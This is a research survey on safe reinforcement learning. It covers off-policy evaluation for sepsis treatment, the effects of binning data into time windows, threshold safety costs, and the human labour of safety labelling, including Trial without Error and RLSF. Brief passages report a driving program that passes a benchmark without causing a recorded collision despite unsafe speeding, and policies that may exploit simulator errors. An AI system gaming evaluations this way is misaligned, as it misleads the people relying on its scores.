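### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Before a hospital tries a new policy, researchers need some idea of how it would perform. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from records of what doctors did. A common version, importance sampling, gives more weight to the stays in which doctors happened to act as the new policy would. Each stay's weight is a product over its decisions:

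w = (new policy's probability of the recorded action ÷ doctors' probability of it), multiplied over all steps

The estimate is the weighted average of the recorded outcomes.

Suppose that each stay has three decisions, and that doctors give a standard dose 90% of the time and a high dose 10% of the time. The new policy reverses these proportions. Each high dose multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each standard dose divides it by 9. A typical set of 1,000 stays would look like this:

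| High doses in the stay | Stays | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 729 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 27 | 9 | 24.3% |
| 1 | 243 | 1/9 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 729 | 1/729 | 0.1% |

One patient carries 73% of the weight, so whether that patient lived or died changes the estimated survival rate by 73 percentage points. Researchers measure this problem with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 1.9.

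Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, report effective sample sizes for real patients. They used 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III and held out 15%, about 2,760, for testing. A policy that acts every hour had an effective sample size of 48 on hourly records and 341 on eight-hour records, which have fewer ratios to multiply. Sun and Tang had already capped the weights and mixed some of the doctors' estimated behaviour into the policy to raise these numbers.

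Sun and Tang also found that the policies with the smallest effective samples had estimated survival close to 100%, and that the estimates fell as the samples grew. Picking the policy with the highest estimate would therefore favour those with the least evidence. They set a minimum sample size to prevent this, but had to choose it by hand.

A second method, *fitted Q-evaluation*, trains a critic on the old transitions to predict the new policy's total reward. It avoids multiplying ratios but still needs accurately recorded transitions. Neither method removes confounding if the state omits something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

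### Measurements at irregular times

Staff take measurements and change doses at irregular times, as the patient's condition or the ward's routine requires. Most learning methods are designed for regular time steps, so researchers combine all the data from each fixed time window into one step, which is called *binning*. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline learning in healthcare and found that 43 had resampled their data in this way.

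Grouping patient data into time windows, or binning, can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises at 14:10 and a nurse increases the insulin at 14:24. If the learner's state is the average for the window from 14:00 to 16:00, it includes the effect of the insulin. To avoid this, researchers often take the state from the previous window. But then the nurse seems to have increased the insulin in response to the earlier, normal readings, and the increase seems to have caused the rise in blood sugar.

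Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping data into time windows reverses the apparent order of blood sugar readings and insulin changes. They used records from 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in the newer MIMIC-IV database, and looked for high readings that preceded an insulin increase and low readings that preceded a reduction. Grouping reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more. Averaging the readings within each window also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

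Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences in a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials. A trained policy acted as the clinician for virtual patients, making decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three offline methods on the resulting records, once with the original timings and once after resampling. They then tested the learned policies on virtual patients who were not in those records.

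Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation on the binned records did not reveal the problem, because it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original timings. The damage may be greater in the simulator than in practice, because the simulator has few variables and random decision times, whereas a real clinician acts sooner when a patient deteriorates.

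Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients. They used batch-constrained Q-learning, which rules out actions that doctors were unlikely to take. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is its estimated survival percentage. The doctors' own value was 94.09. On hourly test records, the main set of policies scored as follows:

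| Step used in training | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3% | 94.1–98.0% | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6% | 94.0–99.4% | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3% | 91.6–96.4% | 50 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, because the high score for four-hour steps is based on a small effective sample. However, the intervals around the scores overlap heavily, and on four-hour test records all four policies scored between 94.4% and 94.9%. When they used a neural network to model the doctors' behaviour during training, shorter steps no longer had a consistent advantage. Frost and colleagues have stronger evidence that binning does harm, because they could run their policies and compare the results with the predictions.

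### Safety costs from thresholds

Clinical records don't contain safety costs, so researchers usually compute them by comparing measured variables with thresholds. This labels every step without a reviewer. Two recent projects use the following rules for sepsis:

| Variable | Violation in OGSRL | Violation in MedGym |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen saturation | below 92% | 88% or lower |
| Urine output | below 0.5 mL per kg per hour | no rule |
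| Blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation | no rule | 4.0 mmol/L or higher |
| Vasopressor dose | no rule | at or above a set cap |

A patient with 90% oxygen saturation is unsafe under the first set of rules and safe under the second. Most of these rules also measure the patient's condition, so someone who arrives with failing kidneys may be labelled unsafe whatever the doctor does. MedGym fills the gaps between laboratory tests by carrying the last result forward, so a lactate label may be hours out of date. Like any hand-written rule, a threshold also misses harms that nobody thought to list.

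*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces OGSRL, a method trained on 18,923 sepsis stays divided into four-hour steps. The state has three fixed variables (age, gender and readmission) and ten changing ones, including oxygen levels, ventilation, consciousness, bilirubin, urine output and total fluids. It leaves out blood pressure, even though vasopressors are given to raise it. The policy chooses exact doses of fluid and vasopressor rather than dose levels. The reward at every step is 1 divided by the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24.

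The oxygen and urine thresholds define the safety costs. Yan and colleagues add a *guardian*, which estimates how well the records cover each combination of state and treatment. The policy incurs a further cost, with its own limit, when it enters a poorly covered region. The policy trains in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases.

In simulated stays, the policy reduced low-oxygen states by 49.8% and low-urine states by 19.6% compared with standard care. Much of the reduction seems to come from the guardian. A version with the guardian but no thresholds still reduced low-urine states by 19.0%, while a version with neither increased low-oxygen states by 90.7%.

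Yan and colleagues also report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, with 1.38% under the policy compared with 6.32% for standard care. **This result is simulated, and no patient received the policy's treatment.** They started with the states of real test patients, let the policy choose doses, used the same nearest-case approach to predict what followed, and counted how many simulated patients reached a "dead" state. Because the policy trained in the same kind of simulator, it may have learned to exploit errors that the evaluation then repeated. The simulator also reproduces any confounding in the records.

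### A simulator for each patient

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with a separate simulator for each of 770 sepsis patients. Each simulator combines simple physiological equations with a neural network fitted to that patient's record. It can predict the patient's state after any length of time, so a policy can also choose how long to wait before its next decision.

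The state has six variables: oxygen saturation, arterial oxygen pressure, bilirubin, consciousness, urine output and lactate. The policy controls inspired oxygen, vasopressors and fluids. The reward penalises a modified SOFA score and vasopressor use. The safety cost counts how many of the three thresholds the patient violates at a decision point.

Wang and colleagues trained a Lagrangian method at three levels of personalisation and tested it on simulators of 70 patients:

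| Policy trained for | SOFA, fixed timing | Time with safe lactate, fixed timing | SOFA, flexible timing | Time with safe lactate, flexible timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The individual patient | 6.41 | 97.5% | 6.20 | 96.0% |
| A group of similar patients | 7.23 | 91.5% | 7.16 | 88.4% |
| The whole population | 7.96 | 89.2% | 7.45 | 89.4% |

Flexible timing improved the average SOFA score at every level, but it reduced the time with safe lactate for the individual and group policies. The individual policies did best, but a hospital could not use them on a new patient because they require a simulator fitted to that patient's own record.

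Safe time also varied widely between patients. Under the population policy with fixed timing, it averaged 89% with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, which means that most patients were safe nearly all the time and a few were unsafe nearly all the time. A safety limit that applies only to the average could accept such a policy. In a second test, on ten patients with dangerously low blood pressure, the population policies kept pressure at or above the safe minimum only about 53% of the time.

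Wang and colleagues warn that their MedGym simulators cannot establish what would have happened under other treatments. Each patient's record contains only the treatment the patient received, so a simulator can match the record closely and still be wrong about a different dose. Another set of hospital records would have the same gap. They offer MedGym for comparing algorithms and say it is not a validated model of real treatment effects.

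### Clinicians reviewing whole patient courses

Clinical notes contain much of what the numerical variables leave out. Ji and colleagues used these notes to check their copy of the AI Clinician. They selected suspicious cases, where the policy recommended a rare and much more aggressive treatment, or where the model predicted that a patient who had died would survive. For each case, they then simulated five possible courses under the policy and compared them with the patient's actual course and full notes.

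One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and earlier notes mentioned signs of fluid in her lungs. Doctors usually gave patients in her state about 30 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The reinforcement learning policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor, which could have made the fluid in her lungs worse. In two of five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, whereas in practice doctors wean a patient off the drug and monitor them before discharge.

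In the other case, all five simulations predicted that the man with lung cancer would be alive after 90 days, although fluids and vasopressors could not treat his cancer. The notes showed that he, his family and his doctors had eventually chosen comfort care. The reward is based only on survival, so it counts that choice as a failure.

Two hand-picked cases can't show how common a fault is, so Ji and colleagues checked the whole dataset. In 52.8% of simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% of such stays in the recorded data. They traced part of the problem to the 20-step limit. The data processing treats patients who are still in intensive care at step 20 as if their stay had ended there, so the model learns that even critically ill patients may leave at any moment. The review found errors that a survival estimate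 alone wouldn't have revealed, though it didn't produce safety labels for training.

### Asking about treatments not given

Reviewers can also estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. Tang and Wiens (2023) call these estimates *counterfactual annotations* in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*. The annotations fill gaps in coverage, but adding them to the data as extra patients biases the policy evaluation.

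Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common. The first always recovers and the second never does, whichever of two treatments they receive, so every policy has a recovery rate of 0.5. The records contain one patient of each kind, both given treatment A. A clinician adds a correct annotation that the first patient would also have recovered with treatment B. If a researcher counts this annotation as a third patient, two out of three recover and the estimated recovery rate rises to 2/3. Tang and Wiens instead split the first patient's weight between the real outcome and the annotation, so each patient still counts once and the estimate stays at 0.5.

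Annotation is harder over a longer stay because the clinician must predict the patient's total future outcome if one dose had been different and the new policy had made every later decision. Each new policy would then need new annotations. Tang and Wiens also study an easier version, in which the clinician assumes that doctors' usual care follows the changed dose. In toy problems and a healthcare-inspired simulator, their method beat standard importance sampling even with biased, noisy or missing annotations. These results don't show how accurately clinicians would answer, and clinicians may disagree with one another.

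### Trials with patients

Very few learned treatment policies have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 used only old records, two used simulated patients, and only three included a prospective human trial. The three trials covered blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. The diabetes trial was a proof of concept, and the incontinence trial was a pilot feasibility study. None of the sepsis studies in the review had tested its policy on patients.

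## What does it cost to label every transition?

Researchers can label a whole hospital database in seconds by comparing recorded measurements with thresholds. Once somebody has written a labelling rule, applying it to a million transitions takes no more of their time than applying it to ten. Where no adequate rule exists, people have to judge each transition themselves, so the work grows with the number of transitions.

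### Where a written rule is enough

A rule needs exact measurements and a definition of harm that holds in all circumstances. Simulators provide both. Besides their highway task, Gelo and colleagues used a simulated seven-jointed arm that must reach a target without entering a spherical hazard region. The first step at which the arm's tip enters the sphere is unsafe, and a program can check this with one distance calculation. A real industrial arm in a fenced cell nearly meets these conditions, because its joint sensors report its position and the forbidden region doesn't move.

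Public roads are different. Suppose a rule assigns a safety cost of 1 to every second outside the lane, with a budget of 3. A car that takes four seconds to steer round a deep pothole at 20 km/h exceeds the budget. A car that drifts over the line for two seconds at 110 km/h on a clear road stays within it. Most people would accept the first and object to the second. Changing the budget doesn't help, because any budget that allows four seconds also allows two.

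A cost that rose with speed would distinguish these two cars, but another pair might differ in the size of the pothole, the behaviour of the animal or the weather, all of which Low and colleagues mention. Both the cost and the tolerated total would have to vary with all of these factors, and they warn that an over-engineered rule may have unintended consequences of its own.

A complete rule for driving would also have to recognise aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, which depend on every nearby car and pedestrian. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, add that people disagree about what counts as unsafe, and that even a finished rule could take a lot of computation in a detailed simulator. Haroon and Fleming likewise say the cost function is hard to write but easy to apply.

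Existing driving benchmarks rely on short lists of rules, which leave out a lot. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a program that speeds up when it should give way but passes the test because the simulation records no collision. They list 32 kinds of threat, drawn from California's handbook for drivers, while two versions of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, have five and nine measures. They say even their own list is incomplete.

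Rules can still do part of the labelling. *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video* (2026) describes a system that labels a car's manoeuvres ten times a second. For one source of recordings, it uses a threshold of 1.5 metres of sideways movement to distinguish a slight nudge round an obstacle from borrowing part of the next lane. People then review all of those segments by hand. The manoeuvre is the same as in the pothole case, and the labels record only what the car did, which is easier to decide than whether it was acceptable.

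### Trial without Error

The best-known attempt to have a person judge every step is *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted a system to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe, even during training. They defined a catastrophe as an action that the human overseer would not accept under any circumstances. Ordinary online learning cannot meet this standard, because it corrects mistakes only after making them.

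The team used three Atari video games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For about 4.5 hours in each game, the overseer watched every frame and the action the learner proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the learner received a penalty. This process labelled every transition as blocked or allowed.

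The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network classifier called the Blocker to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, which meant that it also blocked some harmless actions. The Blocker replaced the person as supervisor for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team chose an event in each game to count as one:

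| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | more than 10,000 | none |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | more than 10,000 | none |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | more than 10,000, or 0.005 per frame | 0.0001 per frame |

The learner still played Pong and Space Invaders well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, it reached states in which the classifier failed.

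An earlier Road Runner classifier had done much worse, with 0.002 deaths per frame. The team spent 20 minutes finding and correcting mistakes in the labels of its 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The death rate fell twentyfold, to 0.0001. Twenty minutes is only 0.06 seconds per frame, too little to judge each one again. The researchers instead reviewed whole episodes and looked for individual frames where the classifier disagreed with the human label. This is a single before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that a few wrong step labels can make a classifier much less effective and that finding them can take little time.

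Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the penalty would be enough on its own, by training a second learner with the same kind of penalty but without blocking its actions. It caused far fewer catastrophes than a learner with no oversight, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, the team traced this to forgetting. Once the learner avoided the bottom of the screen, it stopped receiving the penalty, and its network gradually lost what it had learned. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently, but it did not need new labels for each learner. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other learners, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

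These were easy cases for a human overseer. The team chose only catastrophes that the player could avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Some driving hazards are like this, but in others the decisive mistake comes long before the collision.

### The labour formula

Saunders and colleagues used their experience in Pong to estimate what the same method would cost elsewhere. The total human time C is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations that the person labels:

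C = t × N_all

The classifier needs a certain number of catastrophes to learn from, N_cat. Most observations are safe, so the person has to label many of them for each catastrophe that turns up. If ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

C = t × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds on average, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough. The second column below keeps everything the same except for the learner, which has already learned to avoid the forbidden zone:

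| | New learner | Learner that seldom errs |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label, t | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Observations per catastrophe, ρ | 166 | 100,000 |
| Catastrophes needed, N_cat | 120 | 120 |
| Total time, C | 15,936 s, or 4.4 hours | 9,600,000 s, or about 110 days |
| Labelling time per catastrophe | 2.2 minutes | 22 hours |

The 110 days assume watching around the clock. At 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take one person 16 months, and the resulting classifier would only detect when a paddle is too close to the bottom of the screen.

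A safer learner increases labelling time because the classifier needs examples of both safe and unsafe transitions, and a safe learner produces almost only safe ones. The person spends nearly all of the extra time confirming that nothing is wrong. The second column is realistic, since ρ rose to about 100,000 in the Pong experiment after 200,000 frames. Labelling was feasible in that experiment because it took place at the start, when the learner still entered the forbidden zone every few minutes. A learner that needs less experience can also increase labelling time, because it sooner stops making the mistakes that the classifier learns from.

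Saunders and colleagues suggest using learners that seek out catastrophes early, which would lower ρ. This is reasonable in a simulator but not on a road. They also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges in many rooms. Learners of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all those rooms. Labelling those frames at 0.8 seconds each would take two and a half years without a break.

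Ordinary driving would need far more labelling than either column shows. The drivers in the 100-Car study had roughly one crash in every 550 hours. At ten steps a second, that is about 20 million steps per crash, or 4,400 hours of labelling at the Pong speed. Each crash would supply several unsafe steps, but they would be nearly identical. Driving would probably also need more than 120 unsafe examples, because crashes differ from one another much more than paddle positions do.

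### A thousand hours of driving

Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of recorded driving and wants a safety cost for every transition. At ten transitions a second, the recordings contain 36 million. Labelling them at 0.8 seconds each would take 8,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for four people.

The company could instead cut the recordings into 30,000 episodes of two minutes each and ask a reviewer whether each episode was safe. If a review takes 30 seconds, the whole job takes 250 hours. Each episode has 1,200 steps, which take 960 seconds to label one by one, so step labelling takes 32 times as long, regardless of how much driving there is.

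However, the ratio depends on two assumed speeds. The 0.8-second figure comes from a simple game and one simple question. A shorter conference version by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), also titled *Trial without Error*, gives a faster speed for Space Invaders, where a person labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours, or 0.36 seconds per frame. It also estimates that overseeing all 5 million training frames would take 125 hours, but at 0.36 seconds per frame it would take 500. The learner may have chosen an action only on every fourth frame, which would explain the difference. The 2017 paper assumes that nobody can label faster than 0.1 seconds per label. For a recording with ten steps a second, labelling at that limit takes as long as watching it at normal speed.

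A considered judgment about traffic takes longer. Sun and colleagues showed annotators a planned five-second path for a car alongside an expert driver's path, and asked whether the plan added any threat. Answers took an average of 5.3 seconds for one program's plans and 6.9 seconds for another's, with a median of 4.9 seconds for the second. Spending five seconds on each of 36 million steps would be impractical, but each answer covers five seconds of driving. If reviewers could judge recorded driving as fast as the first program's plans, the company could label 720,000 five-second segments in about 1,060 hours.

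The assumption of 30 seconds per episode is also optimistic, since the reviewer would have to watch a two-minute episode at four times normal speed. *GAZE* (2025) reports trials in which AI models marked up long activity videos before people reviewed them. This reduced the human work per hour of video from 60 minutes to 43. At the faster rate, a two-minute episode would take 86 seconds. In *WorldLens* (2025), annotators scored computer-generated driving videos for qualities such as realism, and each annotation took an average of two minutes and eight seconds. Neither task is a safety review of real driving, but both times are well above 30 seconds.

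Marking the exact start and end of each event is even slower. Annotators for *RoboGaze* (2026) looked for faults in generated videos of robots. They watched each clip at least twice, then replayed each suspected fault at reduced speed to mark its start and end to within a tenth of a second, described it, and rated its severity. One annotation pass took about 24 times as long as the clip.

Applied to the same 1,000 hours of driving, these speeds give very different totals:

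| What the reviewer labels | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of every event | 24 times real time, as in *RoboGaze* | 24,000 hours |
| Every step | 0.8 s, as in Pong | 8,000 hours |
| Every step | 0.36 s, as in Space Invaders | 3,600 hours |
| Every step | 0.1 s, the assumed human limit | 1,000 hours |
| Five-second segments | 5.3 s, as measured by Sun and colleagues | 1,060 hours |
| Two-minute episodes | 128 s, as in *WorldLens* | 1,067 hours |
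| Two-minute episodes | 86 s, as in *GAZE* | 717 hours |
| Two-minute episodes | 30 s, assumed | 250 hours |

Based on the published review times, step labels take three to eleven times as long as episode labels at the two Atari speeds, not 32 times as long. At the assumed human limit, the difference nearly disappears.

### When step labels cost little extra

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer judges every step separately, which a sensible reviewer would not do. Someone who watches a two-minute episode and sees nothing wrong has in effect labelled all 1,200 steps as safe, so only the unsafe episodes need further work.

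Suppose 1% of the 30,000 episodes, or 300, are unsafe. Reviewing all 30,000 at 86 seconds each takes 717 hours. Marking the exact unsafe stretches in those 300 episodes, at 24 times real time, takes another 240 hours. The company would get a label for every step in 957 hours, about a third more than episode labels alone would take.

The saving disappears if violations are common, as they are early in training. If half of the episodes were unsafe, marking the stretches would take 12,000 hours. The saving also depends on reviewers being able to find a stretch to mark. A driver who follows slightly too closely for the whole two minutes may exceed the budget without any one moment standing out. Reviewers can mark the moment of a collision, but they may not be able to tell which earlier decision made it unavoidable. Episode labels therefore save the most labour when unsafe episodes are frequent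 or when it is hard to identify which part of an episode caused the violation.

The frame in which a danger begins is rarely obvious, even when the danger is visible. Annotators for *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a test of whether AI models can warn of accidents in time, had to mark that frame. When they were unsure, they chose a later one, because marking the risk too early would penalise models for reasonable warnings. The same convention would be wrong for training a cost critic, because it labels some of the first dangerous steps as safe. Three researchers also re-examined clips in which less than a second separated the risk from the accident, or which a reviewer had found ambiguous, and removed 14 of 495.

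### Second opinions, software and prices

All of these totals assume one reviewer and no checking. For one part of *DriveStreamBench* (2026), three people independently annotated each driving clip at ten frames a second, and a senior annotator made the final decision. That at least triples the labour. The *RoboGaze* dataset took about 456 hours, of which ordinary annotation took 245. Training the annotators took 49 hours, settling disagreements took another 49, and senior annotators spent 72 on a reference set. Episode review needs second opinions too, so checking adds labour to both episode review and transition labelling, though not necessarily by the same factor.

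Better software improves labelling accuracy more than speed. *ATLAS* (Stanovcic, Sliwowski and Lee, 2026) presents a tool for dividing robot recordings into actions, with keyboard shortcuts and plots of sensor readings next to the video. The tool cut the time per action by at least 6% compared with an established tool. The sensor plots reduced errors in placing the boundaries between actions fivefold compared with video alone, because a camera cannot always show when a gripper makes contact.

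An AI model could replace some reviewers. Sun and colleagues gave their question about added threats to two general-purpose models. Qwen3.5 9B answered correctly 55% of the time and ChatGPT 5.4-Mini 50%, which is close to guessing. ChatGPT 5.4-Mini found only 8% of the threats. After training on human answers, a smaller Qwen model reached 83%. The two general-purpose models are small, so larger ones may do better without such training. The trained model still needed people to label examples first, as the Blocker did.

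Published prices are scarcer than published times. *Object Referring in Videos with Language and Human Gaze* (2018) paid online workers 7.5 US cents to draw a box around an object in a video, name it and write a phrase that identified it. At that price, 36 million step labels would cost $2.7 million and 30,000 episode labels would cost $2,250. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a yes-or-no label for one frame takes less work than that task and a two-minute review probably takes more. An hourly rate gives a fairer comparison. At an assumed $20 an hour, labelling every step at the Pong speed would cost $160,000, and reviewing every episode at the *WorldLens* speed would cost about $21,000.

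A car company could afford either sum, but it would get few examples of dangerous events for the money. At the rates in the 100-Car study, 1,000 hours of driving contain about two crashes and 17 near-crashes. A company that needed hundreds of examples would have to label tens of thousands of hours, unless it had a way to choose which episodes to review.

Labels can also be less frequent than one per step but more frequent than one per episode. Chirra and colleagues show the evaluator a complete episode and then ask for a label on each segment. They note that shorter segments cost more to label. Low and colleagues place checkpoints every 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. Since a violation cannot be undone, the answers at these checkpoints change at most once per episode. For a two-minute drive with a checkpoint every 20 steps, a human reviewer would only have to choose which of 60 two-second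 intervals contained the violation, or none.

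## How are step costs inferred when reviewers can be asked during training?

Episode, segment and checkpoint labels take less of a reviewer's time than step labels, but the cost critic still needs a safety cost for every transition. A *cost model*, a neural network trained on the coarse labels, can infer a cost for each step. If reviewers are available during training, they can label episodes from the new policy, which keeps the cost model's training data current as the policy changes.

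### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes.
2. A reviewer labels some of them.
3. The cost model trains on the labels collected so far.
4. The cost model gives every step in the new batch an inferred cost, and a standard constrained method such as PPO-Lagrangian uses those costs to improve the policy.

Unlike the overseers of the Atari games, the reviewer works between rounds and doesn't have to keep up with the system in real time. New labels are necessary because the policy's behaviour changes. Early in training, the highway car may drift into barriers. Later it may merge at speed into narrow gaps, a manoeuvre that no earlier episode contained, and the cost model's estimate of the danger is only a guess until somebody labels an example.

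The loop corrects missed dangers better than false alarms. If the cost model rates a dangerous manoeuvre as safe, the policy tries it and the reviewer gets a chance to label it. But the policy avoids a harmless manoeuvre that the cost model rates as dangerous, so no new label corrects the error. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this is one reason their policies became too cautious when they kept only the labels from about the last two rounds. The other reason they suggest is that the cost model forgot what it had learned from the discarded labels.

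The policy also has to commit violations for the reviewer to label, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, with a simulated reviewer instead of a person.

### From a segment label to step costs

In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), Chirra and colleagues assume that every step is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1, and that the budget is known. The reviewer labels each segment of k steps as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. A segment can be anything from one step to the whole episode.

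The cost model estimates a probability p that each step is safe. A segment is safe only if all of its steps are, so

P(segment is safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

The obvious way to train the model is to maximise the probability it assigns to the reviewer's labels. This means minimising −log(p₁ × … × p_k) for a safe segment and −log(1 − p₁ × … × p_k) for an unsafe one.

This fails when segments are long. Suppose an untrained model gives every step a 0.5 probability of being safe. For a 500-step episode, the product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. If the reviewer labelled the episode unsafe, the prediction already matches the label almost exactly, so training changes almost nothing and the model doesn't learn which step was at fault. If the reviewer labelled it safe, all 500 steps push the model in the same direction, and the correction is huge. A few such corrections can drive every step's probability close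 to 1. The next unsafe episode then requires the logarithm of a number close to 0, which produces another huge correction. Chirra and colleagues trained a model this way on episode labels and found that the gradient norm, which measures the size of the corrections, started large and then quickly vanished or exploded.

Their solution is a *surrogate loss*, a substitute that is easier to minimise. In the formula for unsafe segments, it replaces

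1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k  with  (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

The new expression is the probability that every step in the segment is unsafe, although usually not all of them are. Its logarithm replaces the long product with a sum of one term per step. In effect, each step receives its segment's label, and the model learns to classify single steps. Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the original loss, so a low surrogate loss guarantees a low original loss.

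Many of the resulting step labels are wrong, because most steps in an unsafe segment may be harmless. The method relies on harmless steps also turning up in safe segments. With enough data, the best estimate for any kind of step is

p = appearances in safe segments ÷ appearances in all labelled segments

The inferred cost is 1 if p is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

### A harmless step that looks unsafe

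Suppose that a reviewer labels 100 highway episodes of ten steps each. Sixty are safe, and each of these has nine steps with a clear road and one step of tailgating. Forty are unsafe, and each has six clear steps, three tailgating steps and one violation, such as forcing another car to brake. Suppose also that tailgating is harmless by the reviewer's standard. The counts are:

| Kind of step | In safe episodes | In unsafe episodes | Estimated chance of being safe | Inferred cost | True cost |
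|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 540 | 240 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Tailgating | 60 | 120 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Violation | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

RLSF marks tailgating as unsafe because it appears twice as often in unsafe episodes as in safe ones. The inferred cost is 1 for each safe episode and 4 for each unsafe episode, which averages 2.2, while the true average is 0.4. The policy would already meet a budget of 1, but training would keep pushing the car to leave more room and drive more slowly because the inferred average is above that budget.

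Shorter segments would help, because a tailgating step could then fall in a segment without the violation. However, Chirra and colleagues prove that the error is certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step, which means going back to step labels. More episodes of the same kind would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

The inferred cost of a step can be too high, as in the example, but never too low. A truly unsafe step never appears in a segment that the reviewer has correctly labelled safe, so its estimated chance of being safe is 0 and its inferred cost is 1. A policy that keeps its inferred cost within the budget therefore also keeps its true cost within the budget.

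This guarantee assumes that every label is correct. If the reviewer misses the violation in five of the forty unsafe episodes, the estimate for that step rises to 5/40, or 0.125, and RLSF still marks it as unsafe. If the reviewer misses it in 21 episodes, the estimate rises to 0.525 and RLSF assigns the violation no cost. Occasional mistakes therefore have little effect, but the cost model leaves out any kind of danger that reviewers usually miss.

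The guarantee also assumes that the labelled data include every combination of state and action the policy will encounter. For a step that never appeared, the estimate is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The neural network still outputs a number by extrapolating from similar steps, but it may underestimate the cost.

Chirra and colleagues tried to offset the excess caution by adding a fixed amount to the budget. In Car Circle, where a simulated car earns reward for circling but must stay between two boundaries, larger additions gave better results. But the policy is sure to be safe only if the addition is no larger than the total overestimate, which nobody knows without the true costs.

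### RLSF's results and its step labels

The tests compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true cost of every step. Chirra and colleagues report the average of six runs for RLSF but only the best run for PPO-Lagrangian, so the comparison favours PPO-Lagrangian. In the Circle tasks and the two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the budget was zero, and the safety figure is the share of steps with a violation. In the Goal and Push tasks, a robot must reach a target or push a box to it without touching obstacles, and the safety figure is the total cost per episode.

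| Task | Steps per label | Reward with true costs | Violations or cost | RLSF reward | Violations or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 45.3 | 0.4% | 36.4 | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 14.3 | 0.84% | 9.4 | 0.54% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 2,787 | 0.42% | 2,113 | 0.06% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 2,947 | 0.16% | 2,783 | 0.05% |
| Point Goal (budget 40) | 1 | 26.2 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 |
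| Car Goal (budget 40) | 1 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 41.3 |
| Point Push (budget 35) | 1 | 6.0 | 26.1 | 2.7 | 30.5 |

With one label per episode, RLSF earned between 65% and 94% of the reward in the first four tasks. Violations were rarer than with true costs in three of those tasks, as expected from its bias towards caution.

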